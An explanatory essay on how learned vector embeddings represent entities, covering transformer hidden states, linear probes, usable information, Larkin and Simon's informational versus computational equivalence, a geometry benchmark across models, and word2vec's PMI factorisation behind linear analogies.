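# What learned vector embeddings capture about an entity, and where their geometry fails

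## What an embedding is and what it would mean for it to capture an entity

In machine learning, an embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network has learned to use in place of a word, a person, a sentence or an image. A network can only do arithmetic, so its inputs must be numbers. The idea is decades old, and Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean* describes how researchers once scored words by hand on features they chose, giving "dog" a high number for furry and a low one for metallic. Today the network sets the numbers itself during training, and many of them don't individually correspond to anything a person could name. The useful information is in the vectors' positions relative to one another, with "dog" closer to "cat" than to "chair".

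Language models compute with such vectors from the first step to the last, which raises the question of how much a vector captures about the thing it represents. In *What's in an embedding?*, Venkatasubramanian (2024) argues that large language models do acquire an empirical, "geometry"-like understanding of the world. But because they build it from incomplete and noisy data, he argues, it is unreliable, generalises poorly and gives little support for inference or explanation. He proposes combining it with the symbolic rules of older AI.

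It is hard to judge whether an embedding captures an entity, partly because people use the word "embedding" for several different vectors. Following one name through one model shows how they differ.

### Barack Obama, from name to next word

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in", it should predict "Hawaii". The model in this example is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that Alibaba released in September 2024.

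The model first cuts the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the later Qwen3-8B, "Einstein" is one token and "Emily Dickinson" is two. Each token has a row in the embedding table, and it gets the same row in every sentence. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary as 152,064 tokens, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) gives the length of its vectors as 3,584, so the table holds about 545 million numbers. If we assume that "Barack Obama" is also two tokens, one for each word, the table has no row for Barack Obama the man. It has one for "Barack" and one for "Obama", and the "Obama" row is also used for Michelle Obama.

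The rows then pass through 28 layers. Qwen is a transformer, the dominant design for language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe each transformer layer as two additions. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each position separately, then transforms what is there. Both add their output to the vector and leave the rest standing. Apart from some rescaling, the vector at the end is therefore

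h₂₈ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention₂₈ + MLP₂₈),

where h₀ is the row from the table. The vector at any stage along the way is a hidden state. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the hidden state at "Obama" can draw on "Barack" but not the other way round, and the person has to take shape at the last token of the name. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that this joining of fragments, such as "Libert" and "arian", is the main business of the early layers.

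*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) traces how the language model Vicuna-13B represents "Diana, Princess of Wales" across its layers. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the name and inserted it into a second run of the model, which was prompted to describe whatever stood in that position. With the vector from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layers 4 and 5 it described a royal title, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself, including her years of birth and death. The layer 6 vector was therefore enough to identify Diana, but it may not have contained biographical facts such as those years, because the layers after the insertion can add what the model learned about her in training.

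In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for single MLP neurons that fire strongly and steadily whenever a particular entity comes up. For Obama they found one in layer 2 (counting from 0), and most misspellings and variants of his name led to the same neuron. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They also replaced an entity's name with an X, gave the X an average vector, and switched on the entity's neuron. On questions that the model could answer with the name in place, a right answer was then among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, against 1.8% with some other entity's neuron. One neuron only adds a fixed direction to the vector, scaled up or down, which can hardly hold everything the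 model knows about a person. The direction seems to identify the entity, with the facts stored elsewhere in the network. It is unclear how general this is, because only 131 of the 200 neurons passed the team's checks and the causal evidence was weaker in the other models they tried.

The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token of the prompt, "in", so information about Obama has to reach that position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes how this usually happens. Early and middle layers add related facts to the vector at the name, and later attention steps extract from it the attribute needed to complete the prompt. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that MLPs play a larger part in the extraction in some multilingual models.

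Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against that last vector h. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) gives this step as p = softmax(Wh). W has one output vector per token, and Wh contains the scores, which measure how well each output vector matches h. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ideally, "Hawaii" gets the highest probability.

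### Three kinds of vector

Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods from the 2010s, give each word a single fixed vector that doesn't change with context. As Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models*, "sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". The rows of a language model's input embedding table are fixed in the same sense. Some fixed vectors represent entities instead of words. Wikipedia2Vec, for instance, learns one for each Wikipedia article, so a person with an article has a vector separate from those for the words in their name.

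A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer in one sentence. A single mention of "Barack Obama" in Qwen2.5-7B produces 56 of them (two tokens, 28 layers), and the next sentence about him produces 56 more. People who refer to "the model's embedding of Obama" have picked one of these vectors, usually at the last token of the name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Phi-2 could regenerate names exactly from their last-token vector 64% of the time without the surrounding context and 93% with it, and concludes that language models do not generally store a whole name in that vector.

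Search and image-matching systems often compress an entire passage or picture into a single vector, so that comparing two items takes one dot product. Engineers train these systems to represent the whole text in that vector, which can encode nearly every token of a sentence. Language models are not trained to do this, so results about one kind of vector may not hold for the other. If one vector per document cannot serve every possible query, for example, that is a serious problem for a search engine but a much smaller one for a language model, which keeps a vector for each token.

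### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the operations are the same with two. Suppose a network had given four things the following vectors (the numbers are invented).

| Item | Vector (x, y) | Dot product with Obama | Cosine with Obama | Readout (x + y − 1)/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | (3, 4) | 25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Merkel | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 1 |
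| Einstein | (0, 5) | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Chair | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For Obama and Merkel, this gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so it measures only the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The difference matters when lengths vary. The vector (6, 8) points in the same direction as Obama's, so their cosine is 1, but their dot product is 50, twice the dot product of Obama's vector with itself.

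A linear map makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones. For example, sending (x, y) to (−y, x) rotates every vector by 90 degrees and leaves all dot products unchanged. A linear map with a single output is a linear readout, and adding a constant makes it affine. The last column of the table is an affine readout for the predicate "is a politician", and a threshold of 0.8 classifies all four items correctly.

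No such readout can compute certain predicates, such as having exactly one of two properties. Let x be 1 for someone who has led a government and y be 1 for a Nobel laureate. Obama is then (1, 1), Merkel (1, 0), Einstein (0, 1) and the chair (0, 0). The readout would need a weighted sum ax + by that exceeds a threshold t when exactly one property holds and not otherwise. Merkel scores a and Einstein scores b, so a and b must both exceed t. The chair scores 0 and must not exceed t, so t is at least 0. But then Obama's score, a + b, also exceeds t, even though he has both properties. Adding more linear maps does not help, because a composition of linear maps is itself a linear map.

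A nonlinear step helps. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) gives 1 for Merkel and Einstein and 0 for Obama and the chair. An MLP layer works in the same way, applying a linear map, then a nonlinear function to each coordinate, then another linear map.

Researchers call a linear readout a probe when they use it to study a network. They record the hidden states for many entities, fit the weights that best predict some property on part of them, and test the result on the rest. The standard review, Yonatan Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), cites one reason for keeping probes simple, which is that a more complex one may work out for itself something that the network never uses. A successful probe shows that the information is available in those hidden states, which often contain more information than the output suggests. According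 to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered sentence structure, facts about the world, and the correct answer in cases where the model had made one up.

### Five questions in one

The question "Does the embedding capture everything about the entity?" combines five separate questions, and a vector can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Is the information there? Taken literally, "everything" is hopeless: 3,584 numbers of 16 bits each come to 7,168 bytes, about 1,200 words of plain text. Taken loosely, the question is too easy. If Obama's vector differs from every other vector, a large enough lookup table could attach any fact to it. Presence only becomes interesting together with some limit on how the information may come out.
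2. Can a simple operation read it? The usual limit is a weighted sum. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts lie along straight directions in the vector space as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with well-documented exceptions.
3. Does the model use it? A probe belongs to the researcher. The model may reach its answer by another route, and finding out means changing the vector and seeing whether the output changes.
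4. Is it exact? Einstein's 0.67 in the table falls on the right side of the threshold, but it is not 0, and no affine readout gives exactly 1, 1, 0 and 0 for those four vectors. That is harmless when the task is to pick the best match. It is a problem when another step of calculation needs the true value.
5. Does it hold outside the training data? A readout can work for new people of a familiar sort and fail for people of an unfamiliar one.

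How well an embedding captures a person's date of death depends on the test. Barenholtz fitted linear probes to predict the year of death of historical figures from the hidden state at the end of their names, using a public set of 37,539 people who died between 935 BC and 2021. On people held out at random, the probe on Meta's Llama-2-7B explained 78% of the variation in dates, so a weighted sum of the hidden state's values recovers much of the information. But the probe mostly placed people in roughly the right century. Half its predictions missed by more than 95 years, and within any one century its predictions barely tracked who died earlier. Averaging the fixed GloVe vectors of the words in each name explained 50% of the variation without any language model. When Barenholtz left everyone who died between 1815 and 2021 out of the fitting, the median error for those people was 337 years,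 compared with about 100 when the test set covered the same periods as the fitting set.

Barenholtz acknowledges that these results don't show whether Llama-2 uses the date when it answers a question. Other experiments show that we can't assume it does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model chose the wrong value from several competing ones, a linear probe on the final layer still found the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information that a probe has found and observe what the model does without it. They found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it.

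A model can also rely on a vector from which a probe recovers little. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count up to ten shapes. In the middle layers, a probe could predict the count with over 90% accuracy from the token that gathers information about the whole image, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. The probe was much less accurate on the tokens at the shapes themselves, yet replacing one of those changed the answer. The study used a small model and 20 pairs of images, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are, but it does show that a weak probe result doesn't prove a vector lacks what the model needs.

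## How the form of a representation makes an inference easy or hard

To multiply 23 by 14 on paper, most people add 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230 to get 322, which takes four single-digit products. Multiplying the Roman numerals XXIII and XIIII (a longer form of XIV) symbol by symbol takes 25 products, because each numeral has five symbols. The products come to two Cs, eleven Xs and twelve Is. Trading ten Is for an X, and then ten Xs for a C, leaves CCCXXII, or 322. The decimal method is shorter because a digit's position shows which power of ten it counts, so multiplying by ten only shifts the digits.

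In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist Marr (1982) used numerals to argue that any way of writing something down makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. Decimal notation makes it obvious that 1,000 is a power of ten but hides the fact that 4,096 is a power of two. In binary, 4,096 is a 1 followed by twelve zeros, which makes it obvious that it is a power of two, but 1,000 becomes 1111101000, which hides the fact that it is a power of ten. Marr also thought that Roman numerals were a key reason why the Romans failed to develop mathematics, which is doubtful, since Greek geometers made substantial progress without place-value numerals.

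### Alice, Georgette and the circle

Venkatasubramanian, a chemical engineer at Columbia University, bases his argument about language models on the same principle. His first premise is that a good representation makes the features that matter for a problem obvious and easy to manipulate. He illustrates this with numerals and with a puzzle. A monk starts up a mountain path at sunrise, rests here and there, and reaches the temple at the top just before sunset. A few days later he starts down the same path at sunrise. Is there a spot that he passes at the same time of day on both trips? Venkatasubramanian considers the puzzle nearly impossible to solve in words or in terms of distances and rates, but trivial for anyone who pictures both trips on one day, with one monk walking up while another walks down, because the two must meet.

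The last two sentences solved the puzzle in words, though, and algebra solves it almost as fast. Let u be the climbing monk's distance from the foot of the path and d the descending monk's at the same time of day. At sunrise u − d is negative, by the end of the day it is positive, and it changes continuously, so at some moment it is zero. The key step is to treat both trips as if they happened on the same day, which a picture, a sentence or a formula can do.

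Venkatasubramanian's second premise is that two people can know the same thing in forms that suit different questions. Alice knows a circle only through its equation, x² + y² = 1, while Georgette knows it only as a drawing with the angles marked around the edge. He asks them several questions, and the table adds Alice's working.

| Question | Alice, from the equation | Georgette, from the picture |
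|---|---|---|
| Are A (0.8, 0.6) and B (−0.8, −0.6) on the circle? | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for both, so yes | Sees that they are |
| Are they at opposite ends? | B is A with both signs reversed, so yes | Sees that they are |
| What is the angle between C (0.866, 0.5) and D (−0.342, 0.94)? | The dot product is 0.174, the cosine of 80° | Reads off 80° |
| Where does x² + y² = 4 cross (x − 1.5)² + (y − 1)² = 1? | Subtracting gives 3x + 2y = 6.25, then a quadratic gives (0.889, 1.792) and (1.996, 0.131) | Reads off about (0.89, 1.79) and (2.00, 0.13) |
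| What is the volume of a sphere of radius 1? | Adds a z² term and integrates, getting 4π/3 | Cannot answer from a flat drawing |

Venkatasubramanian judges that Georgette, who has a picture of the circle, does better on the first four questions, and that Alice, who has its equation, does better on the last. He also points out that Georgette can't justify her answers to anyone who lacks her picture. He concludes that neither understands the circle completely, but that the equation comes closer to its "essence" because it generalises and supports explanation.

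Georgette's lead is smaller than it looks. Alice can see that both signs are reversed as easily as Georgette can see that a point is on the far side. Georgette's method is also less precise. On a drawing with a radius of 5 centimetres, the point (0.8, 0.61) would be 0.3 millimetres outside the circle, which is within the thickness of a pencil line. Even her second crossing point, (2.00, 0.13), is slightly wrong, because a circle of radius 2 reaches x = 2 only where y = 0.

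The third premise is that language models are like Georgette. As evidence, Venkatasubramanian cites Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers extracted about 10 million recurring patterns of neuron activity and measured how close these were to one another. They found patterns for relationship breakups, conflicting loyalties and the phrase "catch-22" near a pattern for inner conflict. He concludes that the model "looks up" what its geometry already shows instead of reasoning its way to an answer, which is why he calls for symbolic rules.

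The evidence shows that related concepts have similar internal vectors. It doesn't support that step, because the same would be true of a model that looked answers up and of one that spent many layers calculating with those vectors. Georgette gets her answers without effort because her visual system finds lines, crossings and opposite ends, which is work the story leaves out. A language model has no visual system to apply to its vectors, so its layers have to compute whatever it gets from them.

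### Equal information, unequal cost

By 1978, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, had distinguished informational from computational equivalence. According to Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, the distinction grew out of a dispute among psychologists over whether people have image-like mental representations, which Simon hoped to settle. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, define two representations as informationally equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other, and vice versa. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. Decimal and Roman numerals, for example, are informationally but not computationally equivalent.

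Larkin and Simon measured the difference on a problem with two weights, three pulleys and some rope. The first weight hangs from a rope that passes over pulley A and helps hold up the second weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B and under pulley C, and pulley C also supports the second weight. The problem is to find how heavy the second weight must be for everything to balance. If the first weighs 1, the rope over A pulls down with 1 on each side, so A pulls on the second rope with 2. The second rope therefore has a tension of 2, and its two strands lift C with 4. The first rope lifts the second weight with another 1, so the second weight must be 5.

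Their simulated solver needed seven inferences to solve the problem in either form. When the problem was a list of sentences, the solver had to search the list for the facts each inference required, and it checked 138 items in all. When the same facts were filed by location, as in a diagram, each inference led to the place where the next one began, so the solver had almost nothing left to search for. The figure of 138 assumes that the solver reads down the list without an index. That is the comparison they intended, because a diagram is in effect an index by position.

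"Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words" argues that a diagram is useful only to people who know the right operations. A chess expert sees an open file where a beginner sees some empty squares, and physics students who have never learned to reason from force diagrams get nothing from drawing them. Whether a form is good therefore depends on both the form and its reader, so a person's impression of a plot of word vectors is a poor guide to what a network can do with them.

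Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, defined explicitness by the reader's effort. He thought it "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". The numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" denote the same number, but only the numeral gives it without a calculation. One of his conditions was that the reader can take in a symbol in constant time. Applied strictly, this would disqualify most sentences, because longer ones take longer to read. Kirsh (2010) extended the idea to notes, sketches and other external aids, which he said "change the cost structure of the inferential landscape".

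The philosopher Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects that defining explicitness by ease of access confuses a property of the representation with an ability of its user. Under that definition, knowledge stored in a network's connections is explicit even while the network is not using it, so the distinction between what a system could retrieve and what it has retrieved is lost. That distinction matters for embeddings because a language model can quickly recall facts about Obama that his vector may not contain. When the question is what the vector contains, ease of access has to mean ease of access from the vector alone.

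In the 1980s the computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described a related problem, that the more a language can express, the harder it can be to work out what follows from statements in it. A table can list who is guilty of each crime, and finding a name in it takes one step. A richer language can also state that the culprit was Ann or Bob. Ten independent statements like that leave 1,024 possible combinations, and a program may, in the worst case, have to consider them all to work out what follows. A drawing has the same strengths and limits as the table. Georgette's circle must have some definite size, whereas Alice can write x² + y² = r², leave r open, and prove things about every circle at once.

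### Measuring what a reader can use

Claude Shannon's information theory does not account for how hard an inference is to compute. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, for a reader with unlimited ability to calculate. Reversibly re-encoding data therefore leaves mutual information unchanged, so XXIII has the same mutual information with any fact about the number as 23 does. No other processing of the data can increase it either. By the data processing inequality, if t is a function applied to data X, then I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for every quantity Y that one might want to predict.

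Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the formula. They choose a set V of prediction rules that the reader may use, for instance all linear ones. A rule f looks at x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is 0 for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half and 6.6 bits for one in a hundred. Then

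H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can reach when it sees X,

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can reach without seeing X,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The last line is the usable information, which is how much X improves this reader's predictions. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include rules that ignore X. If V contains every possible rule, the result is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the result is the share of variance that a linear regression explains, multiplied by the total variance. Barenholtz's linear probe for dates of death in effect measured this kind of quantity.

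Processing can raise usable information, and Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An eavesdropper with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the text of an encrypted message, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted message contains as much information as the plain one. For a reader who can only understand ordinary language, the usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts the message. Decryption adds no facts, but it does a calculation for the reader that no rule in V could do. More generally, applying a rule f to processed data t(x) is the same as applying the combined rule f(t(x)) to the original, and that combined rule may not have been in V. If V already contained all such combinations, processing could not help.

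The theory also allows information to be usable in one direction and not in the other. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product. The case that matters most for probing is that a vector may encode a property in a highly nonlinear form, with high total information about it but low usable information (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026).

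### A disc inside a ring

In a simple example, half of a set of points in the plane lie in a disc of radius 1 around the centre, and the other half lie in a ring between radius 2 and radius 3, with both groups spread evenly in all directions. The task is to tell from a point's x and y coordinates whether it belongs to the disc or the ring. The coordinates fully determine the answer, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it.

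No straight line separates the two groups. If a weighted sum ax + by were above some threshold for every ring point, it would be above the threshold at (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0). It would then also be above the threshold at their midpoint, (0, 0), because the value of a weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of its values at the ends. But (0, 0) is in the middle of the disc. The same argument rules out a sum that is below the threshold for every ring point.

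If V is the set of logistic rules, which turn a weighted sum plus a constant into a probability, the usable information is zero. Each point in the cloud has an equally likely counterpart with the same label on the opposite side of the centre, so reversing the signs of a and b leaves the average penalty unchanged. The penalty is also a convex function of the weights, so averaging two sets of weights gives a penalty no higher than the average of their penalties. Averaging (a, b) with (−a, −b) gives (0, 0), so no logistic rule can do better than one that ignores the position and assigns a probability of one half.

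Adding a third coordinate, z = x² + y², is reversible, since dropping z restores the original data. The disc points have z of at most 1 and the ring points have z of at least 4. In three dimensions, the points lie on a bowl, with the disc at the bottom and the ring up the sides, and the horizontal plane z = 2.5 separates them. A logistic rule that uses z can make its penalty arbitrarily small with a steep enough slope, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

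The result of zero depends on that choice of V. A rule that calls everything to the right of x = 1 "ring" and everything else "disc" gets about two thirds of the points right, because it cuts off one side of the ring. A reader allowed to use such step-shaped rules can therefore extract a little information from x and y. Like a probe's score, a figure for usable information means little without a description of the reader.

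### The same school problems in three forms

Some forms of a question also seem to be harder for language models than others. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) posed each of 158 problems from Indian high-school textbooks in three equivalent forms. The Euclidean form describes a figure in words, such as a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. The coordinate form gives positions in the plane. The vector form uses arrows with components (not embeddings), and the triangle's area becomes half the length of a cross product. Google's Gemini Pro generated the variants, and a panel of mathematicians checked them.

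All eleven models did better on the Euclidean form than on the vector form, by 1 to 14 percentage points. The "all three" column in the table below counts problems that a model solved in every form. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which six of the models had to rewrite coordinate and vector problems in Euclidean form before solving them.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | All three | Euclidean, second experiment | Vector, second experiment |
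|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40% | 94% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 45% | 39% | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 78% | 72% | 67% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 21% | 23% | 12% | 77% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 14% | 13% | 4% | 23% | 16% |

Jawandhia and colleagues interpret the jump in the vector scores as a sign that the stronger models could already solve the problems but had trouble with their form. But scores on Euclidean problems also jumped. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 60% to 94% on these problems, which needed no conversion, so something else in the two-stage procedure, perhaps the extra pass over the problem, must have caused much of the improvement. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved only 54% of the Euclidean problems, while the company's much smaller GPT-OSS 20B solved 77%. This suggests that the test conditions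 lowered some models' scores, since each model had to answer in a strict format and the scoring treated any other reply as wrong.

The gap between forms still looks real, since it remained statistically significant for 8 of the 11 models after the team controlled for question length and symbol density. Its cause is less clear. The triangle's area takes one short calculation in Euclidean form, whereas the vector route takes six subtractions, a cross product and a square root, with a chance of error at each step. Jawandhia and colleagues also suspect that vector problems are rarer in training data, but they can't check this because the companies don't publish their data. They acknowledge that the sample is small, that they didn't try prompts with worked examples, and that their results don't prove that the models lack abstract reasoning. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages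 are probably out of date.

The results fit Larkin and Simon's account, in which the form of a problem determines how much work is left for the solver. They give less support to the comparison with Georgette, because the models did best with a description in words and none was given a picture.

### Whether the picture and the equation really differ

The contrast between geometry and algebra is weaker for embeddings than for Alice and Georgette, because an embedding consists of coordinates. Distance, angle and which side of a line a point falls on all have formulas, which a network computes by multiplying and adding. Calling a model's knowledge "geometric" means that the model can easily compute some quantities, chiefly dot products and weighted sums. No linear readout of x and y can determine whether a point is on a circle, although this is the easiest question for Georgette.

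A network with a nonlinear step can answer it, at least approximately. Two ReLUs give the absolute value of x, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and two more give |y|. Inside the disc, |x| + |y| is never more than 1.42, and in the ring it is never less than 2, so four units and a threshold of 1.7 separate the disc from the ring without squaring anything. The boundary they form is a diamond. If the ring began at radius 1.2 instead of 2, a diamond around the disc would fail because its corners would reach into the ring, but six units, which form a hexagon, would be enough. The narrower the gap, the more sides the boundary needs, whereas x² + y² works for any gap. A network that approximates the rule in this way is calculating, so Venkatasubramanian's choice between looking up and reasoning leaves out much of what networks can do.

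A perfect picture of a circle also contains the same information as its equation. Anyone who knows that a curve is a circle can recover the equation from three points on it, but without that knowledge three points are not enough, because infinitely many other curves pass through them. Venkatasubramanian goes on to compare successive GPT models to drawings made of 20, 100 and 1,000 noisy dots. These drawings don't contain the same information as the equation, because the equation fixes every point on the curve and the dots leave gaps. Re-encoding the dots can't fill those gaps unless the learner assumes what kind of curve it is.

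## How training on text gives word vectors their geometry

Word vectors are learned from noisy counts of which words appear near which others. Word2vec trains on billions of words and has no other source of information, so any structure in its vectors has to come from these counts. The idea that such counts reveal meaning goes back at least to the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

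### From counts to dot products

Raw counts mostly show which words are common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ].

Suppose a text contains a million pairs of neighbouring words, with "king" in 2,000 of them and "throne" in 1,000. By chance, the two words would occur together about 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If they occur together 16 times, the ratio is 8 and the PMI, its base-2 logarithm, is 3. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

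Word2vec gives each word two vectors, w for when the word is at the centre and c for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of centre word and neighbour in the text, it makes k fake pairs by drawing neighbours at random, with common words drawn more often. It then adjusts the vectors so that σ(w · c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is close to 1 for real pairs and close to 0 for fake ones.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot product is best for this task. Say a pair occurs n times in the text and chance predicts m, so that the fake pairs include it about km times. Writing x for w · c, training tries to maximise

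n log σ(x) + km log σ(−x).

The slope of this expression is n σ(−x) − km σ(x), which is zero when σ(x)/σ(−x) = n/(km). The left side simplifies to e^x, so

w · c = log(n/m) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Learning to spot fake pairs therefore amounts to factorising a table of PMI values, each reduced by log k. Factorising means finding two narrower tables, here the w vectors and the c vectors, whose dot products reproduce the original table.

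The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its own best value, and in practice they are much too short. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table of about 36 billion cells, but with 500 numbers per vector, the two sets of vectors contain only about 190 million numbers. Word2vec therefore can't fit every pair exactly, and it fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

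### Why king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram

The best-known result from word vectors is that king − man + woman is close to queen. The table gives invented PMI values for these four words with three neighbouring words.

| Word | throne | prince | beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| queen | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| man | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| woman | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Taking the rows as vectors, king − man + woman = (3 + 1 − 1, 4 − 0 − 2, 2 − 2 − 2) = (3, 2, −2), which is the vector for queen. The arithmetic works because the ratios match. For example, "prince" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen" (a difference of 2 in base-2 logarithms), and also four times as likely near "man" as near "woman".

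In general, suppose that for every neighbour c

P(c | king) / P(c | queen) = P(c | man) / P(c | woman).

Suppose P(c | king) / P(c | queen) = P(c | man) / P(c | woman) for every neighbour word c. Since PMI(w, c) is log P(c | w) − log P(c), taking logs gives PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c). If we replace each PMI with the dot product plus log k, the log k terms cancel, leaving (king − queen − man + woman) · c = 0 for every neighbour vector c. If those vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so king − queen = man − woman and the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives an exact condition of this kind, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) adds error terms for relationships that hold only roughly.

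In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why the ratios should match in real text. They assume that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Each ratio in the table is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum. With d attributes, the whole PMI table fits into d + 1 dimensions, however many words it covers, and every analogy is exact. If the vectors factorise the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms, the attributes' effects multiply instead of adding, and the analogies hold only under narrow conditions.

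Analogies are also hard to destroy because each attribute affects the whole co-occurrence table. An attribute's strength grows in proportion to the number of words, while random errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise, and the analogies still worked well with only as many dimensions as attributes. They also took Wikipedia's counts and deleted the co-occurrences of the pairs being tested, such as "king" with "queen". This barely lowered the scores, because the analogy depends almost entirely on how "king" and "queen" each relate to thousands of other words.

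The assumption of independent attributes is a simplification that leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that only make sense within others. Analogy tests are also easier than they look. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) cites evidence that scores depend on how closely related the four words are, in which case the tests may not measure analogical reasoning. Scorers also usually exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers, because the vector nearest to king − man + woman is often king.

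Transformers don't learn analogies automatically either. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models trained on an artificial task first learned the facts, then how to combine them, and finally how to draw analogies, after the vectors of different categories had lined up. Learning to draw analogies was sensitive to training settings and did not improve steadily with model size.

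### Which dimensions survive the cut

Keeping only the few hundred directions that reproduce a PMI table with the smallest squared error is a poor way to shorten it. The table has a cell for every word pair that never occurs, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Even after those cells are given finite values, most of the available accuracy goes to fitting the extreme values of rare pairs.

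Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, measured the damage with 200-dimensional vectors and a standard set of analogies. Word2vec solved 68.0% of them, and the shortened PMI table 8.4%. Replacing all negative values with zero raised the score to 50.6%. They then simplified word2vec's training objective until they could solve it exactly, and found that the simplified version factorises a different table. If r is the ratio inside the PMI, each cell of this table is

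2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

For "king" and "throne", with r = 8, the value is 1.56. For a pair that never occurs it is −2, the lowest value possible, so rare pairs can no longer dominate. Shortening this table directly gave a score of 66.3%, nearly as high as word2vec's.

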